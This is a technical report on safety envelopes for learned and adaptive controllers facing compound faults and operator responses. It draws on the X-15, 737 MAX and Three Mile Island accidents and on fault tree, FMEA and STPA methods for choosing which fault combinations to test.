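# Safety envelopes for learned controllers under compound faults and operator responses

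## What a safety envelope is and why single-fault tests leave a gap

A safety envelope is the set of conditions from which a controller or a person can still keep a physical system within its limits. Engineers work out these envelopes for aircraft, chemical plants, vehicles and robots, and use them to decide how far an automatic system may go before something simpler has to take over. This has become harder as more control systems learn their rules from data or from trial and error, because nobody can foresee what such a rule will do in an emergency just by reading it. Serious emergencies also often involve several faults at once, and people act on the system while it is failing, mostly to help.

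### The loop and the controllers in it

The plant is the physical system being controlled, such as an airliner or a distillation column. Sensors measure its state. A controller turns the measurements and a target into a command, and actuators (valves, pumps, motors, rudders) turn the command into a flow, a force or a movement. The sensors then measure the plant's response and the cycle repeats, forming a feedback loop. An operator, such as a pilot or a control-room crew, supervises the loop, sets the targets, starts and stops equipment, and takes over by hand when the automation fails.

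Industrial plants put further layers between a command and its effect. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant that makes acetone from isopropanol, with eight conventional control loops, 22 alarms and 11 automatic protective functions. A command in this model passes through four stages. The regulatory controller issues a request; a supervisor, human or software, may modify it; the protective logic overrides both if the plant has crossed a limit; and the valve or pump carries out the final command as far as its condition allows. Equipment faults affect the last stage, so a protective function can correctly command a vent valve to open fully while the damaged valve stays only one-fifth open.

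A controller is a function u = π(x) from the plant's state x to a command u. Engineers conventionally write π by hand, but a learned controller acquires it through training or through adaptation during operation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main methods. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out commands, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward r for each result, and adjusts π to maximise the expected sum of rewards Σ γᵏ r(xₖ, uₖ), where γ < 1 gives later rewards less weight. It deliberately tries some random commands so that it can discover better ones. Imitation learning fits π to recorded pairs of states and commands from an expert, without trial and error. The expert may be a person, or a slow optimising controller whose output a neural network can reproduce much faster.

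Other controllers keep adapting while the plant runs. In *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems*, Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh (2022) divide this adaptation into indirect and direct forms. In the indirect form, a network estimates how the aircraft now behaves, and a control law uses the estimate. In the direct form, the network produces the command. Direct adaptation is simpler and needs less computation, but it overreacts more easily. A high learning rate can make the controller respond so strongly that it drives the actuators to the limits of their travel.

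The newest learned controllers are agents built on large language models, which issue supervisory commands but do not run the fast control loops. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, describe an agent that takes on the plant operator's job of interpreting alarms, procedures and trends after a fault, then finding a way to a safe operating mode without triggering a shutdown. The agent can only propose actions, which a separate validator checks and conventional controllers carry out. *From Detection to Action* (2026) places such agents among attempts to replace or augment human operators, so the line between controller and operator is no longer sharp. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a similar arrangement in robotics, where a language model selects among skills that the robot can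 already execute.

### Not over the cliff yet

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 108 km/h) towards a cliff edge ten metres away has violated no limit. It is still on the road and undamaged, but it can't be saved, because no driver or brake can stop it in ten metres.

The safe set contains every state in which the plant currently violates no limit. The safety envelope is the smaller region from which someone or something can still keep the plant within its limits from then on. The car is still in the safe set but has already left the envelope, and its stopping distance determines where it did so. A vehicle at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the same formula to find the largest safe region for a robot approaching a wall. At 30 m/s, with brakes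 that deliver 8 m/s², the car needs about 56 metres.

Papers use different terms for these sets, which causes confusion. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, but its "constraint set" is what this report calls the safe set, and its "safe set" is the envelope. The largest envelope that any permissible controller could achieve is often called the viability kernel, as in *Safe Value Functions* (2021).

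An envelope belongs to the plant together with its controller. Hobbs and colleagues stress that its size, shape and even existence depend on the controller. It depends equally on control authority, the range of forces, flows or movements that the actuators can still deliver. If the braking force is halved, the car needs 113 metres to stop instead of 56, so a car 80 metres from the edge is outside its envelope as soon as the brakes weaken, even though its position and speed have not yet changed. Something similar happens in the acetone plant. Vyas and Mercangöz found that none of the single supervisory actions they evaluated led to recovery in four of their twenty fault scenarios, all of which include a loss of cooling in the condenser that turns the column's vapour back into liquid. For an operator limited to one of those actions, the plant was probably outside its envelope from the start,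 or very soon after.

### Faults, and what people do about them

A sensor fault corrupts a measurement, as when a pressure gauge in the acetone plant reads 1.2 bar too low. An actuator fault restricts or freezes what the controller can deliver, such as a heater stuck at full output or a pump that stops. A process fault changes the plant itself, for example through a leak.

A compound fault is two or more faults present together, whether they are independent, one triggered another, or they share a cause. A latent fault stays unnoticed until another event makes it matter. For example, a dead motor in a standby pump does no harm until the main pump stops. A common-cause fault disables several components that the designers assumed would fail independently. Nuclear Engineering International cites the tsunami at Fukushima as an example. Software can also be a common cause. Bao, Shorthill and Zhang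 point out that most redundant designs for digital protection systems in nuclear plants use similar platforms or code in every channel, so a single defect can be present in all of them. Two copies of one trained network would share every defect, so the same misleading input would produce the same bad command from both.

Operator responses need to be classified as carefully as faults, including by their timing. In the acetone plant, the reflux pump returns condensed liquid to the top of the distillation column. If the pump stops and nobody acts, a low-liquid limit triggers a protective trip (an automatic shutdown) 6.9 minutes later. In a separate test, the monitoring software took about two minutes to confirm this fault, which would leave the operator about five minutes to start the standby pump. A start within that time is both correct and timely, while the same command at minute eight is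 correct but too late because the plant has already shut down.

A wrong response does nothing or makes matters worse, even if the operator understands the fault correctly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Single Failures and Nuclear Operator Training* describes a hypothetical operator who switches off the only surviving emergency generator because it is noisy. Software can make the same kind of error. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that an agent can identify a fault correctly and still recommend a step that hastens a trip.

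An operator can also misdiagnose a fault and then respond correctly to that diagnosis. Suppose the pressure gauge reads low and the operator, trusting the reading, closes the vent. That is the right response to low pressure, but if the gauge is faulty, it raises a pressure that was normal or already too high. This kind of error needs its own class because more training in the procedure won't prevent it; the operator followed the procedure. Misdiagnosis is common enough to plan for, at least when a machine makes the diagnosis. At the first confirmed alert in each of the twenty scenarios, a rule-based diagnoser ranked a fault that was really present first in 14 cases, and two language models did so in 15 and 18. The pairs they confused included a restricted vent and a biased pressure gauge, which have similar early symptoms.

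### The single-failure idea

Engineers have long assumed that any one component can fail, counted the failures it causes as part of the same event, and shown that the system still performs its safety function. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) explains that this is necessary because, when a system is deployed in large numbers for many hours, every complex component can be expected to fail somewhere, sometime. An airliner therefore has two engines and can land on one, and a car has brakes on more than one wheel.

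The single-fault rule keeps the number of tests manageable. The acetone plant's fault library holds 18 mechanisms, which makes 18 single-fault tests, compared with 153 pairs and 816 triples before any variation in timing. An outsider can check the result because each test either passes or fails. The rule also forces redundancy, since a design with a single pump cannot survive losing it. If faults are independent, ignoring pairs looks reasonable, because two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands would fail together only once in a million. However, Hellström (2024), of the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, warns that dependencies between redundant parts can undermine redundancy, one of the most important principles for dependable safety functions in Hellström's view.

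Assuming independence is not the only problem. If the car in the earlier example is travelling at 30 m/s, and its brakes lose half their force and the driver reacts 1.5 seconds late, the stopping distances are as follows.

| | Driver brakes at once | Driver brakes 1.5 s late |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking force | 56 m | 101 m |
| Half braking force | 113 m | 158 m |

An engineer who tests one disturbance at a time finds that 113 metres is always enough to stop, adds a margin, and declares the car safe at 120 metres from the edge. The car passes every test, but it goes over the edge when the brakes are weak and the driver also reacts late. This can happen without a shared cause or an unusual interaction, because each disturbance uses up distance the car needs to stop under the other.

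Real plants have interactions, so a second fault can take away the remedy that made the first one survivable. The standard response to a rising temperature is more cooling, but Vyas and colleagues note that reducing the plant's throughput may be better once a fault has pushed the cooling system to its maximum. Single-fault results can also mislead. When the pump that draws product from the acetone plant's reflux drum stops, the drum overfills and the plant trips after 12.4 minutes. The remedy is to start the standby pump. If the drum also has a leak that began four minutes before the pump stopped, the plant trips 36.8 minutes after the leak began, because the drum is too empty, and starting the standby pump cannot refill it. Both the limit at risk and the right response differ from those in the test of the pump alone. These figures come from a simulation of a hypothetical plant, but the same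 balance between liquid in and liquid out would apply in a real one.

Single-fault tests also leave out operator actions that coincide with a fault. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a 1981 nuclear industry standard told designers to treat an operator error as a potential single failure. But a designer can meet that requirement by testing the error in place of a component failure, without ever testing the two together. The NRC's *Multiple Equipment Failures in Safety-Related Systems (Generic Letter 79-24)* (1979), a letter from the US nuclear regulator, describes a case in which both occurred. An operator entered a wrong test signal and a steam valve then failed to close, which set off an emergency injection.

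For learned controllers, the best evidence on this point comes from flight tests. NASA and Boeing fitted a modified F-15B with a directly adapting neural network and flew it between 2006 and 2008 with structural damage and with control-surface faults. Emami and colleagues report that the network generally improved pitch performance significantly under structural damage. Results under control-surface faults were mixed, ranging from a slightly better pitch response to a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses feed each other. A test of the same fault without a pilot could not have revealed this oscillation. A revised network did much better in 2009, but the programme's lesson was that complexity and unpredictable behaviour under unexpected faults were serious obstacles to using adaptive control, especially in crewed aircraft.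 Newer simulations of language-model agents provide weaker evidence, because Vyas and Mercangöz stopped the plant's clock while each agent deliberated, so their tests could not show whether a correct response would have come too late.

A learned controller's output is usually harder to predict in unfamiliar conditions than a conventional controller's. A conventional loop applies the same short formula everywhere, so an engineer can work out its output for a reading it has never received. A trained network's response is shaped by its training data, and little constrains its output far from that data. Schoellig and colleagues discuss this as distribution shift, and their overview lists the closed-loop guarantee for reinforcement learning without a model of the plant as "none intrinsic". One fault moves the measurements away from normal operation. Two together may move them to a region that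 neither fault reaches alone, so passing a test of each fault separately is not evidence that the controller will work in that region. Training under randomised conditions compensates for part of the mismatch, but it reduces performance by an amount that is hard to know in advance. Gao and colleagues add that when several conditions change at once, it becomes difficult even to identify what the robot has to adapt.

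Accident records are a good starting point for showing that a learned controller stays safe in such cases, because they show which combinations have occurred and what people did about them. The next step is to choose which combinations to test and to describe plausible operator responses precisely enough to use in calculations. Both are needed before anyone can compute an envelope that covers faults and human commands together, and build the mechanism that enforces it during operation. Simulation can search for dangerous combinations that nobody listed, and trials of learned controllers show how they perform in practice. Regulation and the safety case come last, along with the question of how much passing a single-fault test shows about safety.

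## What accidents show about faults combined with human responses

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that, by 2014, only one accident had killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane went out of control near Mach 5 and broke up. Few such vehicles have carried people, so we can infer little from this count about how safe adaptive control is. But investigators have documented the accident almost second by second, and it combined an electrical fault, a controller that retuned itself, an instrument with two meanings, and a pilot and ground crew busy with a flight plan.

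The other accidents in this section, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and Three Mile Island, involved conventional automation. They are relevant here because the assumptions that failed were mostly about what people would see and do, and learned controllers also depend on those assumptions.

### The X-15's adaptive controller

A B-52 bomber carried the single-seat X-15 to 45,000 feet (13.7 km) and released it for a flight of about twelve minutes. The tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air near the top of the climb, so the pilot steered with small rocket motors called reaction controls. NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15s, and only the third had the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Honeywell.

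NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 controller worked. A simple model converted the pilot's stick movement into the rate of rotation that an ideal aircraft would have. The controller subtracted the measured rate from the ideal rate, multiplied the difference by a gain, and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. A higher gain makes the aircraft follow the model more closely, but if the gain is too high, the loop oscillates. The right gain differs greatly between thin and dense air, so the MH-96 adjusted it during flight. It raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, close to instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size.

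*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, gives the test the MH-96 used to adjust its gains as y = |G(s)δ| − k. Here δ is the controller's output, G(s) is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability would appear, and k is the amount of oscillation the designers accepted. The gain fell when y was positive and rose when y was negative. The MH-96 was therefore adaptive only in that it tuned one gain for each axis of rotation.

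The test worked only if oscillation at those frequencies came from a gain that was too high. Electrical noise, turbulence and vigorous stick movements could produce the same signal and lower the gain unnecessarily. The opposite error was more dangerous. A large command could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so the gain rose past the safe value and the loop became unstable. The tail surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second, and once the oscillation drove them at that rate, it sustained itself as a limit cycle. These surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in one axis could leave no control in the other. NASA reports that this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

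The MH-96 nevertheless proved reliable over 65 flights, and NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain system in the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere. But pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed in flight, because the redundant channels and the adaptive gain compensated. The controller also cancelled the small trim changes by which pilots normally notice that the landing gear has moved or that the engine is pushing off-centre. The pilots liked the help but were uneasy about losing familiar cues.

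### From the electrical arc to the break-up

The timeline below follows Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time | Aircraft and automation | Pilot and ground control |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 leaves the B-52 with all systems normal | Major Michael Adams ignites the rocket |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, a motor in an experiment starts arcing; noise enters every telemetry channel | Six seconds later, ground control tells Adams he is on track |
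| 10:31:28 | Malfunction lights are on for the flight-data computer and the instruments | Adams reports the lights |
| 10:31:34 | The lights stay on | Adams changes his main attitude display to its precision mode and takes flight data from the inertial system |
| 10:31:40–10:32:00 | The nose starts drifting slowly to the right | Adams rocks the wings as planned, but banks too far |
| 10:32:28 | The pitch and roll dampers have disengaged | Adams reports the loss |
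| 10:33:05 | The MH-96 remains engaged | Adams takes direct control of the reaction controls with the left-hand stick |
| 10:33:25 | The drift continues | Ground control tells Adams he is a little high but in good shape |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends | Adams has just reported that control feels "squirrelly" |
| 10:34:01 | The aircraft is spinning | Adams reports the spin; ground control asks him to retract the experiment |
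| 10:34:30 | The spin stops and an inverted dive begins | |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle and swings the tail surfaces from stop to stop | |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up | |

The arcing motor drove a probe in a pod on the right wingtip, and this was the probe's first high-altitude flight. Management had not required environmental tests of such equipment because it did not consider experiments critical to flight. Barshi and colleagues call that omission the latent cause of the accident. The electrical anomaly "coupled into" the aircraft's guidance and control, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, whereas management had assumed that a payload fault would stay in the payload. The single arc was a common-cause fault because it disturbed the controller, the pilot's flight data and the ground's telemetry.

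Adams's main attitude instrument had a normal mode, used for most of the flight, and a precision mode that pilots selected only occasionally. The instrument was in precision mode when he began using the left-hand stick, but the evidence suggests that he responded as if it were in normal mode. He did not correct the drift in yaw. His response resembles that of the operator who closes a vent because a faulty gauge reads low. Adams was also under an extremely high workload and had no backup source of reliable flight information at that altitude. The original investigators speculated that he was prone to spatial disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected him during the boost or the experiments.

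Ground control had better information than the pilot but did little with it. The telemetry had turned erratic, and a controller noticed that its altitude and speed readings differed from the radar's. Another team member saw unusually large servo movements during the wing-rocking and reported that Adams was having trouble controlling the aircraft. The flight controller acknowledged the malfunction lights and the lost dampers, yet kept telling Adams that he was on course. About two and a half minutes passed between the first report of the lights and the spin. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when it had clear signs of malfunction.

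The last assumption to fail was that Adams would disengage the MH-96 when he took the left-hand stick to fly manually. He should have done so, but the evidence indicates that he forgot. He then recovered the aircraft from a hypersonic spin, and seven seconds later the controller, still running, began the oscillation that tore the aircraft apart. NASA attributes the oscillation to the saturation problem the agency had already encountered in flight. Barshi and colleagues judge that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented it.

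Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, describe the loss of control as "inevitable" once equipment failures had shaped the pilot's decisions. The flight could still have been recoverable before that point. The aircraft was probably inside its safety envelope while an abort was still possible and someone might call for it. If the ground crew would never have called for an abort, the aircraft may have left the envelope much earlier, even with the same equipment.

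### Would a modern adaptive controller have coped?

This question mattered in practice to NASA because the adaptive controller on its Space Launch System rocket uses ideas from the X-15's. NASA's *Learning from a 1967 accident* (2015) says the agency ran its new analysis of the crash alongside flight tests of the rocket's controller in 2013.

In 2008, Dydek and colleagues simulated the X-15 with a reconstructed MH-96 on a typical high-altitude mission. After 80 seconds, they cut the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80%. Much as in the accident, the aircraft's heading drifted to around 15 degrees and stayed near there for a while, then the aircraft fell into a spinning dive and the gains began to cycle.

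They then replaced the MH-96 with a two-part controller. The first part was a conventional baseline, tuned at ten points along the planned path. The second added an adaptive command θᵀx + θ_d, where x is the aircraft's measured state and the weights θ and offset θ_d change continually to reduce the error e between the aircraft and a reference model.

The important improvement is in how the new law handles saturation. When an actuator reaches its limit, the aircraft falls behind the model whatever the weights are. An ordinary adaptive law keeps changing its weights as if they caused the lag. The new law calculates e_Δ, the part of the error due to the limit, and adapts only to the remainder, e − e_Δ. It also keeps the weights within a fixed bound. With the same 80% fault, the new controller completed the mission about as well as it did without the fault. Dydek and colleagues concluded from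 this that modern controllers would have safely flown "all of the 200 flights, without a single exception."

Their simulation does not support so broad a claim. They had no flight recordings and reconstructed events from the radio transcript. The weakened tail surface was their guess at what the electrical disturbance might have done. NASA's timeline shows 166 seconds of electrical noise, ending just before Adams reported the spin, and NASA does not list a damaged tail surface among the causes. The simulated pilot was a standard feedback formula that always received the true altitude and speed and always steered back towards the planned path, so it could not misread a display or forget a switch. From 10:33:05 the real pilot was firing the reaction controls directly, so a better automatic controller could not have corrected those inputs.

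The stability proof has limits as well. It uses equations linearised around the commanded path, and a spinning aircraft is far from that path.

The claim is more plausible for the last seconds of the flight. A controller that allowed for saturation might well have avoided the final limit cycle and given Adams a chance to pull out of the dive. But the simulation does not test this, because the simulated aircraft never recovers from its spin. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), a later version of the work, makes more cautious claims. It discusses how the controller "might have led" to the crash, and it describes the new design plainly instead of calling it "provably correct". The work is good evidence that newer adaptive laws handle one actuator fault better than the MH-96 did, but weak evidence about the combination of faults and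 human responses that killed Adams.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor and several alarms

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a conventional automated system that operated in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. If a single sensor's reading of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was above a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

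Boeing tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes the tests. In an engineering simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser at the same rate and for the same duration as MCAS would have, up to the system's maximum authority. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, because it wanted to test the pilots' response to the stabiliser movement regardless of its cause.

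Under the assessment's assumptions, pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a special procedure or exceptional skill or strength. They would also act immediately to relieve the heavier control forces and follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which told manufacturers to assume "immediate action" without specifying a number of seconds.

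On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots tested the hazard again in a simulator and the classification stayed the same.

The false sensor reading set off several warnings as well as MCAS. On both accident flights, the captain's control column began shaking around take-off to warn of an imminent stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, and the crew received alerts about this. The Ethiopian crew also received a general caution. All of this began before MCAS first moved the stabiliser, so the pilots were already dealing with several apparent problems when they were supposed to recognise that movement at once.

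Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS, an automatic trim system, pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS because it could not operate with the flaps out. The crew may not have known why this worked. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but their last corrections did not fully reverse them.

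On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the angle-of-attack sensors differed by 59 degrees. The FAA had already issued an emergency directive instructing crews to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them after the second automatic movement of the stabiliser. This stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser had already moved so far out of trim that the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Two brief trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact indicate that the electric trim was on again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

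The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts affect pilots' responses. It made seven recommendations, all to the FAA. They called for Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX with every alert that could accompany a fault, and for other manufacturers to do the same wherever they had assumed an immediate and correct pilot response. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and build those methods into certification. Finally, it recommended that the FAA set design standards for systems that help pilots find the most urgent action among many alerts, and then require aircraft to have such systems. The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports, but it based its criticism of the simulator tests on Boeing's own account of what it had done.

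These accidents required only one equipment fault, a wrong sensor reading, and Boeing had tested the most dangerous effect of that reading. A rule requiring designers to also test pairs of equipment faults would not by itself have exposed the problem.

### Three Mile Island: the wrong measure of water

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 also involved conventional automation. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A control-room light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Someone had also left valves closed in the backup feedwater lines, creating a latent fault.

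Emergency pumps started automatically and injected water into the reactor's cooling system. The operators then cut the injection back because the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, was high and rising, and they had been trained to avoid filling that tank completely. The level is normally a good guide to the amount of water in the system. But steam was leaving through a valve at the top of the tank, so the level could rise while the reactor was losing water, and part of the core melted. The automatic response was correct, and the operators overrode it for a reason that would have been sound in almost any event they had practised.

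### Patterns to build into tests

Boeing's simulator trials and the X-15 simulation by Dydek and colleagues both start with the effect of a fault, a moving stabiliser and a weak tail surface respectively, and leave out the cause. This saves work but omits the cause's other effects, including much of what the pilot would see. A tester can include them by injecting the fault where it begins, as a false sensor reading or noise on a supply line, and letting it spread through models of the controller, the displays and the alarms. In both the X-15 and MAX accidents, one event disturbed the automation and misled the pilots, so testing controller and display faults separately, and assigning a tiny probability to the two together, would miss both accidents.

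Tests of control changes should include cases where the operator completes only part of the procedure. Adams took manual control but left the MH-96 engaged. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched the electric trim off and then on again. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser has four main steps: hold the column, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, switch off the electric trim, and trim by hand. Leaving out one step at a time adds only four tests, and reversing a step after completing it adds a few more. The equivalent test for a learned controller has a fallback controller take over while the learned one still has access to some of the actuators.

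A test should also continue after the first successful correction. The Lion Air crew countered MCAS many times, so a trial that stopped after one or two corrections would have counted as a success. The danger came from MCAS activating repeatedly and from a few incomplete corrections at the end.

Supervisors need the same scrutiny as equipment. The X-15's ground controllers had radar data that the electrical noise did not affect, so they could have served as an independent check, but they were managing a schedule of experiments and kept comparing the flight with the plan. A safety argument that relies on a remote supervisor has to state what that person is looking at, what else they are doing, and who has the authority to stop the operation.

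Adaptive controllers can also hide how little control authority is left. In the simulation by Dydek and colleagues, the new controller kept the damaged aircraft close to its planned path while the actuators spent long periods at or near their limits. Someone watching only the path would have seen an almost normal flight, but another fault or a sharp command could have required more than the controls could deliver. Tests of learned controllers should therefore record whether the plant stayed within its limits, how much authority remained at each moment, and whether the operator could have known how much remained.

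### The rescues that are missing from the record

Accident records are a biased sample of what people do, because they omit most successful rescues. Suppose 100 crews face the same fault and 90 land safely. Half of the crews that land and half of those that crash switch a system back on after turning it off. The accident records would show this action in five of the ten crashes, so an investigator might reasonably suspect it as a cause, although it makes no difference to the outcome in this example.

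On the flight immediately before Lion Air 610, a different crew flew the same MAX with the same 20-degree disagreement between the sensors. The control column shook for the whole flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew on to a safe landing, trimming by hand.

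That captain also turned the electric trim back on, as the Ethiopian crew apparently did, so the act alone does not explain why one aircraft landed and the other crashed. How far the aircraft was out of trim and how much time remained probably mattered more, and a tester needs to vary both. The NTSB could make this comparison only because the next flight crashed. Otherwise, the only record of the recovery might have been what the captain told an engineer after landing about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the control-feel system.

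## Choosing which combinations of faults to test

Accident records show which kinds of fault combinations cause harm, but a new plant has no accident record of its own. Its engineers have to identify the dangerous combinations from the design, then choose a small enough set to test. The methods for doing this come from conventional engineering, and most give little guidance on controllers whose rules are learned rather than written by engineers.

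### From a loss to a list of faults

The analyst first lists the losses that the plant's owners will not accept. For the acetone plant, these might be an injury, a release of flammable vapour and a ruined column. For each loss, the analyst then identifies one or more hazards, which are plant states that could cause it, such as a column pressure above what the vessel can withstand. If each hazard is written as a measured quantity with a limit, the hazards also define the edges of the safe set, and a tester can use them to decide whether a run has failed.

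Fault tree analysis works backwards from a hazard. The analyst asks what could cause it directly, then asks the same about each cause, until the answers are faults in single components. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. Boolean algebra reduces the tree to its minimal cut sets, which are groups of faults that together produce the hazard, with no fault that could be left out. Each minimal cut set with two or more faults is a candidate for a compound-fault test.

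Suppose a column's controller opens a vent when the pressure rises, and a separate protective trip shuts off the heat if that doesn't work. The controller's protection fails if the vent is blocked (V) or the pressure gauge reads low (G). The trip fails if its relay sticks (R) or the gauge reads low, because both use the same gauge. The pressure therefore passes its limit if

(V or G) and (R or G) = G or (V and R).

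A faulty gauge alone is enough to cause the failure, and so is a blocked vent combined with a stuck relay. A fault tree includes only the common-cause faults that the analyst puts in it. If the analyst had given the gauge a different name in each branch, as though the plant had two gauges, the same algebra would have produced four pairs of faults and no single fault.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works forwards, listing every way each component can fail and tracing each failure to its consequences. This can reveal hazards that nobody thought to put at the top of a fault tree, but it considers only one failure at a time. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, recount that an early Apollo calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of success. NASA then gave up numerical risk analysis and relied on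 FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident in 1986. In the handbook, which NASA commissioned, they argue that a combination of several likely, nearly harmless events is often worse for safety than one rare mishap.

It also warns that FMEAs cannot be combined to make a fault tree. In the acetone plant, for example, an FMEA would list the stopped product pump and the leaking drum separately, and combining the two entries would not show whether the drum overfills or empties when both faults are present. An analyst can fill in a matrix with one cell for each pair of faults, as the handbook does for a fuel system, but must analyze each pair separately.

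Fault trees have gaps too. The software company PTC, in *Explicit Modeling*, cautions that finding every combination in a large system is very difficult, so analysts may omit some without noticing. A tree also cannot contain a loop, so the analyst has to cut each feedback loop somewhere. An ordinary AND gate ignores the order of events and the delays between them. Dynamic fault trees, which the NASA handbook covers, add gates for events that matter only in a certain order, but the analyst still has to know that the order matters.

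### Unsafe commands with nothing broken

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the idea that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed, as Leveson explains in *STPA Handbook*. Thomas (2020) sets out the four steps of the analysis in *STPA Introduction*. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and looks for scenarios that could lead to them. The control structure includes operators as controllers, so the analyst examines their commands in the same way as the software's.

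*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) gives four ways a command can be hazardous. The examples below apply them to starting the acetone plant's standby reflux pump.

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Needed but not given | The main pump stops and nobody starts the standby |
| Given when it is unsafe | Someone starts the standby while the drum is empty |
| Given too early or too late | The start comes at minute eight, after the plant has tripped |
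| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Someone stops the standby before the main pump is working again |

*STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2017) includes among the causes component failures, feedback delays, conflicting commands, a controller's wrong model of the process, and incorrect adaptation. For example, a learned controller might reduce condenser cooling to save energy while an operator raises the feed rate. Each change would be acceptable alone, but together they would produce more vapour than the condenser can liquefy. An analyst who combined only component failures would miss this case.

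Advocates of STPA and proponents of fault trees disagree about how much the older methods miss. Thomas, in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, maintains that fault trees overlook flawed requirements, bad interactions and software errors. But the definition in the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* explicitly allows human and software errors as events. A more defensible criticism is that a tree can include an event labelled "software error" without helping analysts identify which command, in which state, would be the error.

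*STPA Primer* claims that STPA finds a superset of the causes that other techniques identify. Even if that is true of the kinds of cause, a list of causes does not include probabilities, so an analyst cannot use it alone to decide which of two pairs of faults to test. The analyst can also record that a learned controller might cut the cooling too early, but cannot read its rule to see when it would. It therefore makes sense to take the faults from fault trees and FMEA, take the commands and their timing from STPA, and use simulation to find out what the controller does.

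### Counting the runs

To turn a pair of faults into a test, the tester has to decide when each fault starts and how the operator responds. The acetone plant's 18 fault mechanisms make 153 pairs and 816 triples. For example, each added fault might start at one of five times, some before the first fault and some after, and the tester might want six operator responses.

- Pairs: 153 × 5 × 6 = 4,590 runs
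- Triples: 816 × 5 × 5 × 6 = 122,400 runs

At one minute of computing per run, the pairs take about three days on one computer and the triples take 85 days. These figures assume one severity for each fault. With three severities, such as a vent that opens to a fifth, a half or four-fifths of its travel, the pairs grow ninefold to 41,310 runs and the triples grow 27-fold to more than three million. Different feed rates or product targets would multiply the totals again, and hardware tests take far longer than a minute. Testers therefore have to shorten the list, and any method of doing so can remove a combination that matters.

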